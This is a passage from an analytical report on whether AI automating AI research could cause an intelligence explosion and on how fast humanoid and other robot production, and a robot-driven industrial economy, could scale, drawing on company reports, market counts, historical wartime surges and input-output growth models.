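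According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work overall would go only about 35% faster.

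OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. People still set the research priorities, and *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth shows how much the company values AI programmers, but it measures an input to research rather than its results, and nobody outside the company knows how small the share was at the start.

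Cunningham and colleagues combined such evidence into a test of whether AI progress would accelerate even if the numbers of people and chips stopped increasing. They multiply the return on research, which is close to *r*, by the amount that more capable AI adds to research effort and the amount that better software adds to capability. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

They set the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each grown about threefold a year. They measured the effect of software on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute increases by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, and they assumed that more efficient software has the same effect as more compute. The product of these two values and the effect of capability on research effort is then above 1 only if each index point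 raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate how close AI companies are to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the 15% threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain. The researchers conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

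This conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would raise the return on research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Gains in programming productivity also raise research effort by a smaller proportion, because research needs chips as well.

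In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam concluded that OpenAI's models had not improved on real research tasks even as they improved elsewhere. If he is right, the feedback from AI to AI research may be weaker than benchmark scores imply. Cunningham and colleagues likewise report that AI systems often failed at complex debugging, although they beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems.

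If AI can improve some parts of AI development but not others, progress could speed up briefly and then stall. For example, if AI could improve only one of two equally costly training steps, efficiency could at most double.

The speed of progress alone can't show whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number were 0.8, for instance, an improvement worth one point would lead to 0.8 points in the next development cycle, 0.64 in the one after, and eventually five points in total, including the original one. Progress could therefore be several times faster than it would be without AI's help and still not sustain itself. If the number rose just above 1, improvements would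 begin to compound, but several cycles could pass before anyone noticed.

In late September, 22 researchers called on governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary, they write that preliminary evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less. They expect that within two years AI will be able to do most research projects that now take months, according to the Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026). They also accept that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could slow or prevent an explosion, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

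The warning is notable because some of its authors can see the companies' unpublished results. But its published evidence includes Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's days-long tasks, so the warning doesn't independently confirm those measurements. A government can also have good reason to prepare for an intelligence explosion that is less likely than not.

### From AI research to all human intelligence

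An intelligence explosion would begin when AI could replace the researchers at leading AI companies. GovAI notes that there are only thousands of them, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. That is still far fewer than the world's 8.3 billion people, and these AI researchers would all be doing the same kind of work.

The formula for *r* gives a rough estimate of how long AI systems would take to match the number of people. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the chips in use in March 2026 were equivalent to about 40 million brains. Suppose AI could do all AI research, and each brain-equivalent of computing could run one AI system as capable as a person. Without any new chips, software would have to become 205 times as efficient, which takes about 7.7 doublings. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the whole increase would take a little over five months when *r*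 is 1.2 and about two years when it is 0.7. A single developer with a tenth of the world's chips would need 11 doublings, which would take six and a half months when *r* is 1.2 and six years when it is 0.7.

So if AI reaches that starting point, it could soon outnumber people as thinkers even without a true explosion. But the starting point assumes a great deal, since an AI that can do all AI research may be unable to do many other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable across the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become much better at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly, while improving slowly at tasks where data are scarce or success takes years to judge. An advance in narrow research could also improve broad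 capabilities, for example if it led to AI that learns a new job from a few examples.

Matching humanity also involves discovering things that nobody knows yet, and a billion copies of an AI biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops: AI improving software, AI designing better chips, and AI automating chip production. The last two depend on factories and are slower to start, but they could continue after software had reached its limits.

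The models therefore bear mainly on whether AI could quickly go from matching AI researchers to surpassing any individual at similar work. They are weaker evidence about Musk's larger claim. Under these models, his date of around 2031 is possible if AI takes over AI research by about 2029 and the resulting abilities turn out to be broad. But the date of that takeover comes from extrapolating time horizons on software tasks, *r* could be above or below the threshold, and nobody has measured how far narrow abilities carry over to other work.

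## Robot production today, past production surges and supply limits

A company can copy AI software in minutes, but it has to build each robot out of metal, motors and batteries. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly manufacturers could increase output if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand was almost unlimited. It assumes that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help to build robots.

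### Output of five kinds of robot

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

If every trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots in 2031. These appear to be running totals rather than annual output, since production of 33 million wheeled robots a year, doubling every 42 months, would reach only about 108 million a year by 2031. Musk's forecast of at least 100 million humanoids by May 2031 exceeds the 75 million projected from the humanoid trend, which is the fastest of the four.

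Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend for two reasons. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines could do little useful work, so past sales don't show how many a factory owner would buy. They still give the trend some weight, since makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines, but they give more to quadrupeds, which customers already use for inspection and security. Chinese makers have undercut the quadruped prices of the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

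### Who bought humanoids in 2026

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 (Gizmochina, 2026). For the first half of 2026, IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier (TechNode, 2026, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 for the same period, a rise of nearly 300%. Another estimate was 19,100 (TechNode, August 2026).

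Counterpoint expected makers to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026. They shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint data reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), so the forecast looks likely to hold. If it does, output will have roughly tripled in a year, doubling about every seven months, which is a little slower than the earlier trend.

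The uses of humanoids had changed less than the number shipped. Over 60% of those Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the production of training data for AI, and another 19% greeted or guided customers. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, which together come to about 4,000 robots in six months. In the August estimate, over 70% of shipments went to "industrial and commercial" uses. The two estimates could be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that perform at events, but the higher figure would then be weak evidence of useful work.

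Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter growth in humanoid robot shipments, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The market leader, AgiBot, expected to have about 1,000 robots at one Chinese theme-park operator by year-end. Some other AgiBot models load machines and assemble parts at electronics and car-component factories. Galbot's robots had moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies. Counterpoint described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

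The Chinese state is also an important customer. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026) attributes much of China's demand to government "robot schools", which collect data for training AI. The schools could stop buying once they have enough robots, or their data could make humanoids useful.

Webtekno also reports that the average humanoid cost $29,600 in the first half of 2026, down from $37,000 a year earlier. This is an average selling price, because it equals IDC's revenue figure divided by the number of robots. If cumulative production grew about as fast as shipments, the price fell by around 9% per doubling of cumulative production, which is a rather shallow experience curve. But the average also depends on which models sold best, and many customers bought small, cheap ones.

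### Whether humanoids can learn to use their hands

The best-known sceptic about humanoids is Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He too has a commercial interest, because his present company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take over. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) starts with the usual reason for giving a robot a human shape, which is that it could do any manual job without changes to the workplace. To do that, it would need something close to human dexterity.

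At the time, Tesla and its rival Figure planned to teach their robots mainly with videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues that videos leave out most of what hands sense. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including some 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force. He cites a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After her fingertips were numbed with an anaesthetic, she took about four times as long, although she could see as well as before.

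Brooks doubts that robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of data in the way that AI systems learned to recognise speech and images and to write fluently. He argues that engineers first put the data for those systems into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, receive sound that software has already split into frequency bands, a technique that telephone engineers developed long before. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He also suspects that developers are wrong to train robots to learn which movement should follow each sensor reading, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

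One reader objected beneath the essay that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that she couldn't, for instance, reach into a bag and find the right object by feel. Another reader suggested that robots could replace touch with other sensors, such as ultrasound or infrared. Brooks did not dispute this, and said he was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough. A third pointed out that sceptics had once said machines couldn't master language without experience of the world, but conceded that language models had the internet to learn from and that no collection of data on that scale exists for hands.

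Denain and Rivière reply, more practically, that warehouses and light manufacturing, where demand is likely to grow first, don't need a fully dexterous hand, and that better software often makes up for simple hardware. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has trained robots to do precise work with plain grippers. This is a good argument that makers could sell many more robots without solving the problem Brooks describes. It doesn't show that a humanoid could do every manual job, an assumption behind Musk's estimates of robots' economic output.

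Tesla's plans have since moved somewhat closer to Brooks's position. According to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), Tesla intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks repeatedly, and to combine what they learn with human demonstrations and video. Robots that handle real objects can collect data on force and slippage if their hands have the right sensors. Musk and other executives still described the hand as the hardest part of the robot.

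Brooks also objects to humanoids on safety grounds. They stay upright by using powerful motors to correct their balance, and when one falls, its legs can swing with great force. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so the safety of small models is weak evidence that full-size ones are safe. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a walking full-size humanoid. A commenter who appeared to speak for the manufacturer Agility Robotics replied that a version safe to work beside people was about two years away, and that factories can keep robots in fenced areas, as they have long done with robotic arms. Fences would not be acceptable in a home, however.

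Brooks expects plenty of robots called "humanoids" within fifteen years, but he thinks they will have wheels, grippers or a third arm. Counterpoint's survey of the humanoid market already includes Galbot, whose S1 has two arms and runs on wheels. If the term keeps broadening, forecasts of humanoid numbers will become easier to meet.

### How quickly production has surged before

Suppose that robots do become useful enough for demand to soar. Denain and Rivière look for comparable shocks in the past and compare how fast output grew each year before and after them:

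| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about level | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
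| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about level | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They take ratios of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable, which exclude rubber and drones, and multiply a robot's present annual growth by these ratios. Quadruped output, for example, doubles every ten months, or grows about 2.3-fold a year. After a shock it would grow roughly three- to fivefold a year, and they put the new doubling time at five to eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, it would be 10 to 16 months.

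Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, which no robot company can do. But a robot that replaced much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to its makers than anything in the table. The cases also show how much starting conditions matter. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government funding, whereas the expansion that took drone output above 2 million a year began in small workshops without production lines. Humanoids are more like tanks than small drones, since Tesla's design has about 10,000 parts. Because production surged in all six cases, the table can't show how often production of a promising product fails to surge.

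Denain and Rivière then imagine a shock at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid production will by then have slowed to doubling about every nine months, which would bring output to about 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime-style growth would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories and gears

Past surges show only that such growth is possible, so Denain and Rivière also check what robot makers would need, starting with new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months.

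To estimate floor space, they use Agility's factory in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Assuming true capacity is 60% of the target, they get 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for cars. Ten million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, which they equate with roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that building these plants would take 40,000 workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. The estimate for running them may be much too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its factory, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000, which is still a small workforce for a major world industry.

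Components are a tighter limit. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The design that Denain and Rivière use has six planetary reducers, for joints that bear weight, and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year even if every other industry gave up its supply. That is around 30 times the number made in 2025. Torque sensors and precision encoders would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year and servo motors at 4.5 million, but cameras and bearings would not limit production.

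Tesla's latest robot hand has about 50 actuators, and if other makers copy it, each robot could need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They require precision to a few thousandths of a millimetre, though not clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand.

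Taking factories and parts together, they estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030, if the surge came at the end of 2027:

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or beyond the likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

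The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Even the most optimistic figure falls well short of Musk's forecast. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 15 million a year at the end of 2030, and kept growing at the same rate, makers would have produced about 19 million humanoids by May 2031, about a fifth of the 100 million he predicted.

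Without a surge, the numbers are much smaller. In September 2026, IDC raised its forecast for 2030 to just over 750,000 humanoids a year, from its August estimate of 500,000.

### Tesla's targets and output

In March 2025, Musk told Tesla's staff that he hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and perhaps 50,000 in 2026. Omdia put Tesla's 2025 shipments at between 150 and 500, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Counterpoint estimated Tesla's share at around 5%, or about 800 robots. Tesla keeps its robots for its own use, so shipments may understate how many it built, but neither estimate is close to the target of 5,000.

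Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had begun producing its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, on lines designed for high volume. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla converted the space where it had built the Model S and Model X until early May. The conversion therefore took under six months, slightly less than the range Denain and Rivière give for such projects. But Tesla did not say how many robots it had made and, according to 易, left Optimus's production capacity blank in its quarterly report.

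Musk's new target is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) calculates this as 1.04 million a year. At that rate, Tesla would make more humanoids in a week than all the world's makers shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Its yearly output would be five times what Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world at that date, and twice what today's supply of reducers could support. Tesla could partly avoid a reducer shortage because it designs some of its own gears, but someone would still have to build the capacity to make them.

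Tesla plans still larger capacities of a million robots a year in Fremont and eventually 10 million in Texas. But Musk told investors that output would rise slowly over the next year, because a shortage of any one of the robot's 10,000 parts limits how many Tesla can finish, and that engineers still had to improve the robot's AI, reliability and working life. He expected to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Until then Tesla will use most of the robots itself, and many will be practising tasks instead of doing paid work.

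### What the banks forecast

Investment banks publish the most widely quoted long-range forecasts. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts just over a billion humanoids in use by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, twice the number of cars today. The banks nearly agree about workplaces, where Morgan Stanley forecasts about 930 million humanoids in 2050 and Bank of America's figures imply 1.1 billion in 2060. The main difference is in homes, where Morgan Stanley expects only 80 million and Bank of America about 2 billion.

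Banks earn commissions when clients trade shares and fees when companies go public, so they benefit from excitement about a new industry. Unitree, the second-largest maker of humanoids, listed its shares in Shanghai in 2026, and AgiBot was preparing to list. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) reports that when Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China that June, it also raised its target share price for Leaderdrive, a maker of precision components, from 269 to 464 yuan. But the bank's analysts also warned after a trip to Shenzhen that the industry could end up with too many factories, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

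At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It doubled the forecast to 28,000 in January and raised it to 50,000 in June. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* notes that the figure covers only sales to outside customers, so robots that makers keep for themselves did not cause the rise. Bank of America's March forecast of 90,000 shipments worldwide for 2026, by contrast, was probably too high. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to reach that total, more than in the first three quarters combined.

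Morgan Stanley has had to more than triple its forecast for the current year, so it can't know the number for 2050 precisely. New evidence has also hardly affected its long-range forecast. In May 2025 it forecast 302.3 million humanoids in China by 2050, and it gave the same number a year later, after it had already doubled its estimate for 2026. Going from IDC's forecast of 750,000 a year in 2030 to a billion robots in use by 2050 would take growth of about 36% a year for two decades, if each robot lasts six years. Growth is much faster than that now, but few industries have kept up such a rate for so long.

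Neither bank expects humanoids to outnumber people by the end of its forecast. Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids in 2060, fewer than one for every three people. Musk expects 10 billion by 2040.

### Building and replacing 8.3 billion robots

Once the number of robots stops growing, makers only have to replace those that wear out:

robot stock = yearly output × service life

If a humanoid lasts six years, maintaining a stock of 8.3 billion, one for each person alive today, requires about 1.4 billion new robots a year. Six years is an assumption, because nobody has run humanoids in daily work long enough to know how long they last. The figure would be 2.8 billion if they lasted three years, and about 700 million if they lasted the twelve years that the International Federation of Robotics assumes for industrial robots. Doubling a robot's life therefore has the same effect on the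 eventual stock as doubling output.

Smartphone makers already sell roughly that many units, about 1.25 billion in 2025. Car makers produce a little over 90 million vehicles a year, but each is much heavier. At 60 kilograms each, 1.4 billion humanoids would weigh about 83 million tonnes, roughly 60% of the weight of all the vehicles made in a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that making that many robots would take some 2,800 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 8.3 billion planetary reducers a year, compared with the 3 million made today.

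Smartphone sales grew much faster than motor vehicle production. The world made a few thousand motor vehicles in 1900, about 10 million in 1950 and 97 million in the peak year of 2017. Smartphone sales rose from around 120 million in 2007 to nearly 1.5 billion in 2016, doubling every two and a half years. But phone makers had a head start, because they were already selling over a billion simpler mobile phones a year in 2007 and could use many of the same suppliers.

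Humanoid output has to double almost 15 times to go from 50,000 a year to 1.4 billion. That would take until about 2035 if output kept growing at its 2026 pace, and until about 2063 if it grew at the pace of smartphone output. If drones and vacuum cleaners count as robots, makers already produce about 50 million a year, and output has to grow 28-fold rather than 28,000-fold.

Reaching the final stock quickly would require even more factories than maintaining it. On the path Musk described to CCTV, where the number of humanoids grows tenfold every five years, the stock would still be growing by 58% a year when it passed the human population. Makers would then have to produce about 4 billion robots a year, both to expand the stock and to replace old machines. If the stock levelled off soon afterwards, demand would fall to 1.4 billion a year and two-thirds of the factories would be idle. Investors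 who foresaw this drop would build fewer factories, which would slow the last stage of growth, unless they expected people to want several robots each.

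## Models of robots building robots

Denain and Rivière's production estimates assume that people build and run the robot factories. Musk expects robots to take over that work, and his forecast of well over a billion humanoids within ten years depends on it. If robots could do every job in making more robots, from mining ore to final assembly, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Forethought and Binder have both tried to calculate how fast the resulting industrial explosion could be.

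### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's 2025 research note on the subject, think the explosion could begin before capable robots are common. AI that can do office work could watch human workers through cameras and microphones, advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would make firms three times as productive, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. But well-run firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying these factors probably counts some of the gain twice. The extra workers would also need machines and materials.

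Robots would then gradually replace the workers. The network of factories would reproduce as a whole, with some factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. These could reproduce faster than larger machines. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals can't do industrial work such as building a power station, but they show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly.

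They expect all this to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Developers can train AI on far more records of office work than of physical work, and even a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, but the hardware was no better than today's.

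One method compares what factories produce with the value of their buildings and equipment. Using data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Davidson and Hadshar put American manufacturers' capital at $5.4 trillion in 2022 and the value they added that year at $2.6 trillion. (They print both figures in billions, which can't be right, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of a US economy then worth some $26 trillion.) If all that added value had been new factories and machines, manufacturers could have doubled their capital in about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6). This calculation leaves out wages, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running automated factories day and night would more than offset them. They also suggest that very capable AI could make the factories two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

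The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume it would do twice as much per hour as an average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But five months is too short, because a robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory. If a maker normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, but the number of factories has to double in one, that charge becomes ten times as large. If the doubling takes two years, the charge becomes only five times as large, and each robot earns $480,000 in that time, nearly five times its price. Building factories in weeks would also cost much more than building them in a year or two. Davidson and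 Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

The two methods agree only after adjustment. Their initial estimates are 25 months and 5 months, and the adjustments that bring both near a year are guesses about how well AI would run factories and how much it would cost to build factories quickly. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and put less weight on the payback method. Their main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

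An experience curve could make later doublings faster. If robots and the equipment that makes them cost half as much, the same effort produces twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar cite research suggesting that this takes about three doublings of production in the economy as a whole, and they expect between one and five for robots. If it takes three, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. But mines, power stations and factories would have to become cheaper too, because any that didn't would eventually limit the rest.

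### How fast an economy can reproduce itself

A robot factory buys steel and electricity, so a full calculation has to include the steel mill, the power station and their suppliers. Input-output tables make this possible by listing what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes ore and electricity. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and in 1945 used them to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to compile the US table. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

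With this information, one can calculate the self-reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in making more capital. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries, but two are enough to show the idea.

Imagine an economy with a single kind of machine, which can work either in a steel mill or in a workshop that makes more machines. In a workshop, one machine makes three new machines a year. In a mill, it makes enough steel for 1.5. Each new machine therefore takes four months of a machine's time in the workshop and eight months in the mill, or one machine-year in total. If 100 machines are in workshops and 200 in mills, the workshops can make 300 new machines a year and the mills supply exactly enough steel for them. Suppose a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The growth rate is then:

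*g* = 1 / (1/3 + 1/1.5) − 0.1 = 0.9 a year

New machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously, and the economy doubles in ln 2 / 0.9 years, or about nine months. The economy grows this fast only if the industries are in the right proportions. With 60 machines in workshops and 240 in mills, the workshops could make only 180 machines a year at first, and the mills would make more steel than the workshops could use.

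In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using the latest detailed tables, which cover 2017. He solves:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the goods an industry uses up, *D* the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and *K* the capital it needs. Nothing is left for people to consume. The solution gives the maximum growth rate *g* and the proportions in which the industries have to grow.

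Binder then adds two industries, robots and data centres, to do the work of every human employee. He assumes no other new technology. If every plant runs around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance, the central growth rate is 0.788 a year, so output doubles in about ten and a half months. At plants' present operating hours, it doubles in 15 months. In the resulting economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with under 5%. Robots account for only 1.4%.

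The tables are good evidence about what today's industries need, but weaker evidence about an economy with 16 times today's share of machinery, because the calculation assumes that every additional steel mill or machine shop works as well as the average existing one. It also treats the United States as a closed economy, though American factories use many imported parts.

### What slows the growth down

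Binder reports how the growth rate changes as he adds more realistic conditions. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it, with plants running around the clock:

| Condition | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing replace workers at central cost estimates | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 12 months |
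| New equipment waits one month and new buildings six before use | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

At $30,000 each, robots are a small part of the capital that the economy needs, so their cost has little effect on the growth rate. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to 18 months. Over ten doublings, this adds more than six years, although Binder writes in his August 2026 article that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect the growth rate. A tenfold increase covers only part of the uncertainty about computing, since Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the human brain extends to a hundred times his central estimate.

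Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. A company that ties up machinery in an unfinished factory for two years loses little if the economy grows by 3% a year, but if output doubles every ten and a half months, the machinery could have multiplied more than fourfold in that time. A two-year delay for buildings alone would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 per year. But the relevant delay is only about half the construction time, because builders don't need all the materials on the first day.

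Most metals would cause little trouble. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Copper is the hardest case. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. Miners now work ore that is roughly 0.5% copper, and in an economy ten times as large they would be working ore that is about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring long before ores became that poor.

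Oil is a tighter limit. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. There is much more coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder finds that an economy run entirely on electricity would have a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs he expects in 2030. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through the night, so a reliable solar grid would cost more and the economy would grow more slowly.

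Binder's summary seems too optimistic about energy. The row in which mines and wells need twice as much capital is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power, but its rate of 0.70 is well above both of his figures for an electric economy. Reducing the solar figure in proportion for delays and consumption gives roughly 0.2 a year, or a doubling time of about three and a half years.

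How much people consume is a choice, so the tables can't determine it. Binder takes the last row from a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against faster growth later. He calculates that if the economy reinvested half its output, both its size and the amount of goods going to people would double every 20 months. Competition between countries could raise reinvestment, while voters who wanted better living standards immediately could lower it.

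### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply only after industries reach the right proportions. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools, like the toy economy with too few workshops. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition for 71 industry groups while keeping consumption at its present level.

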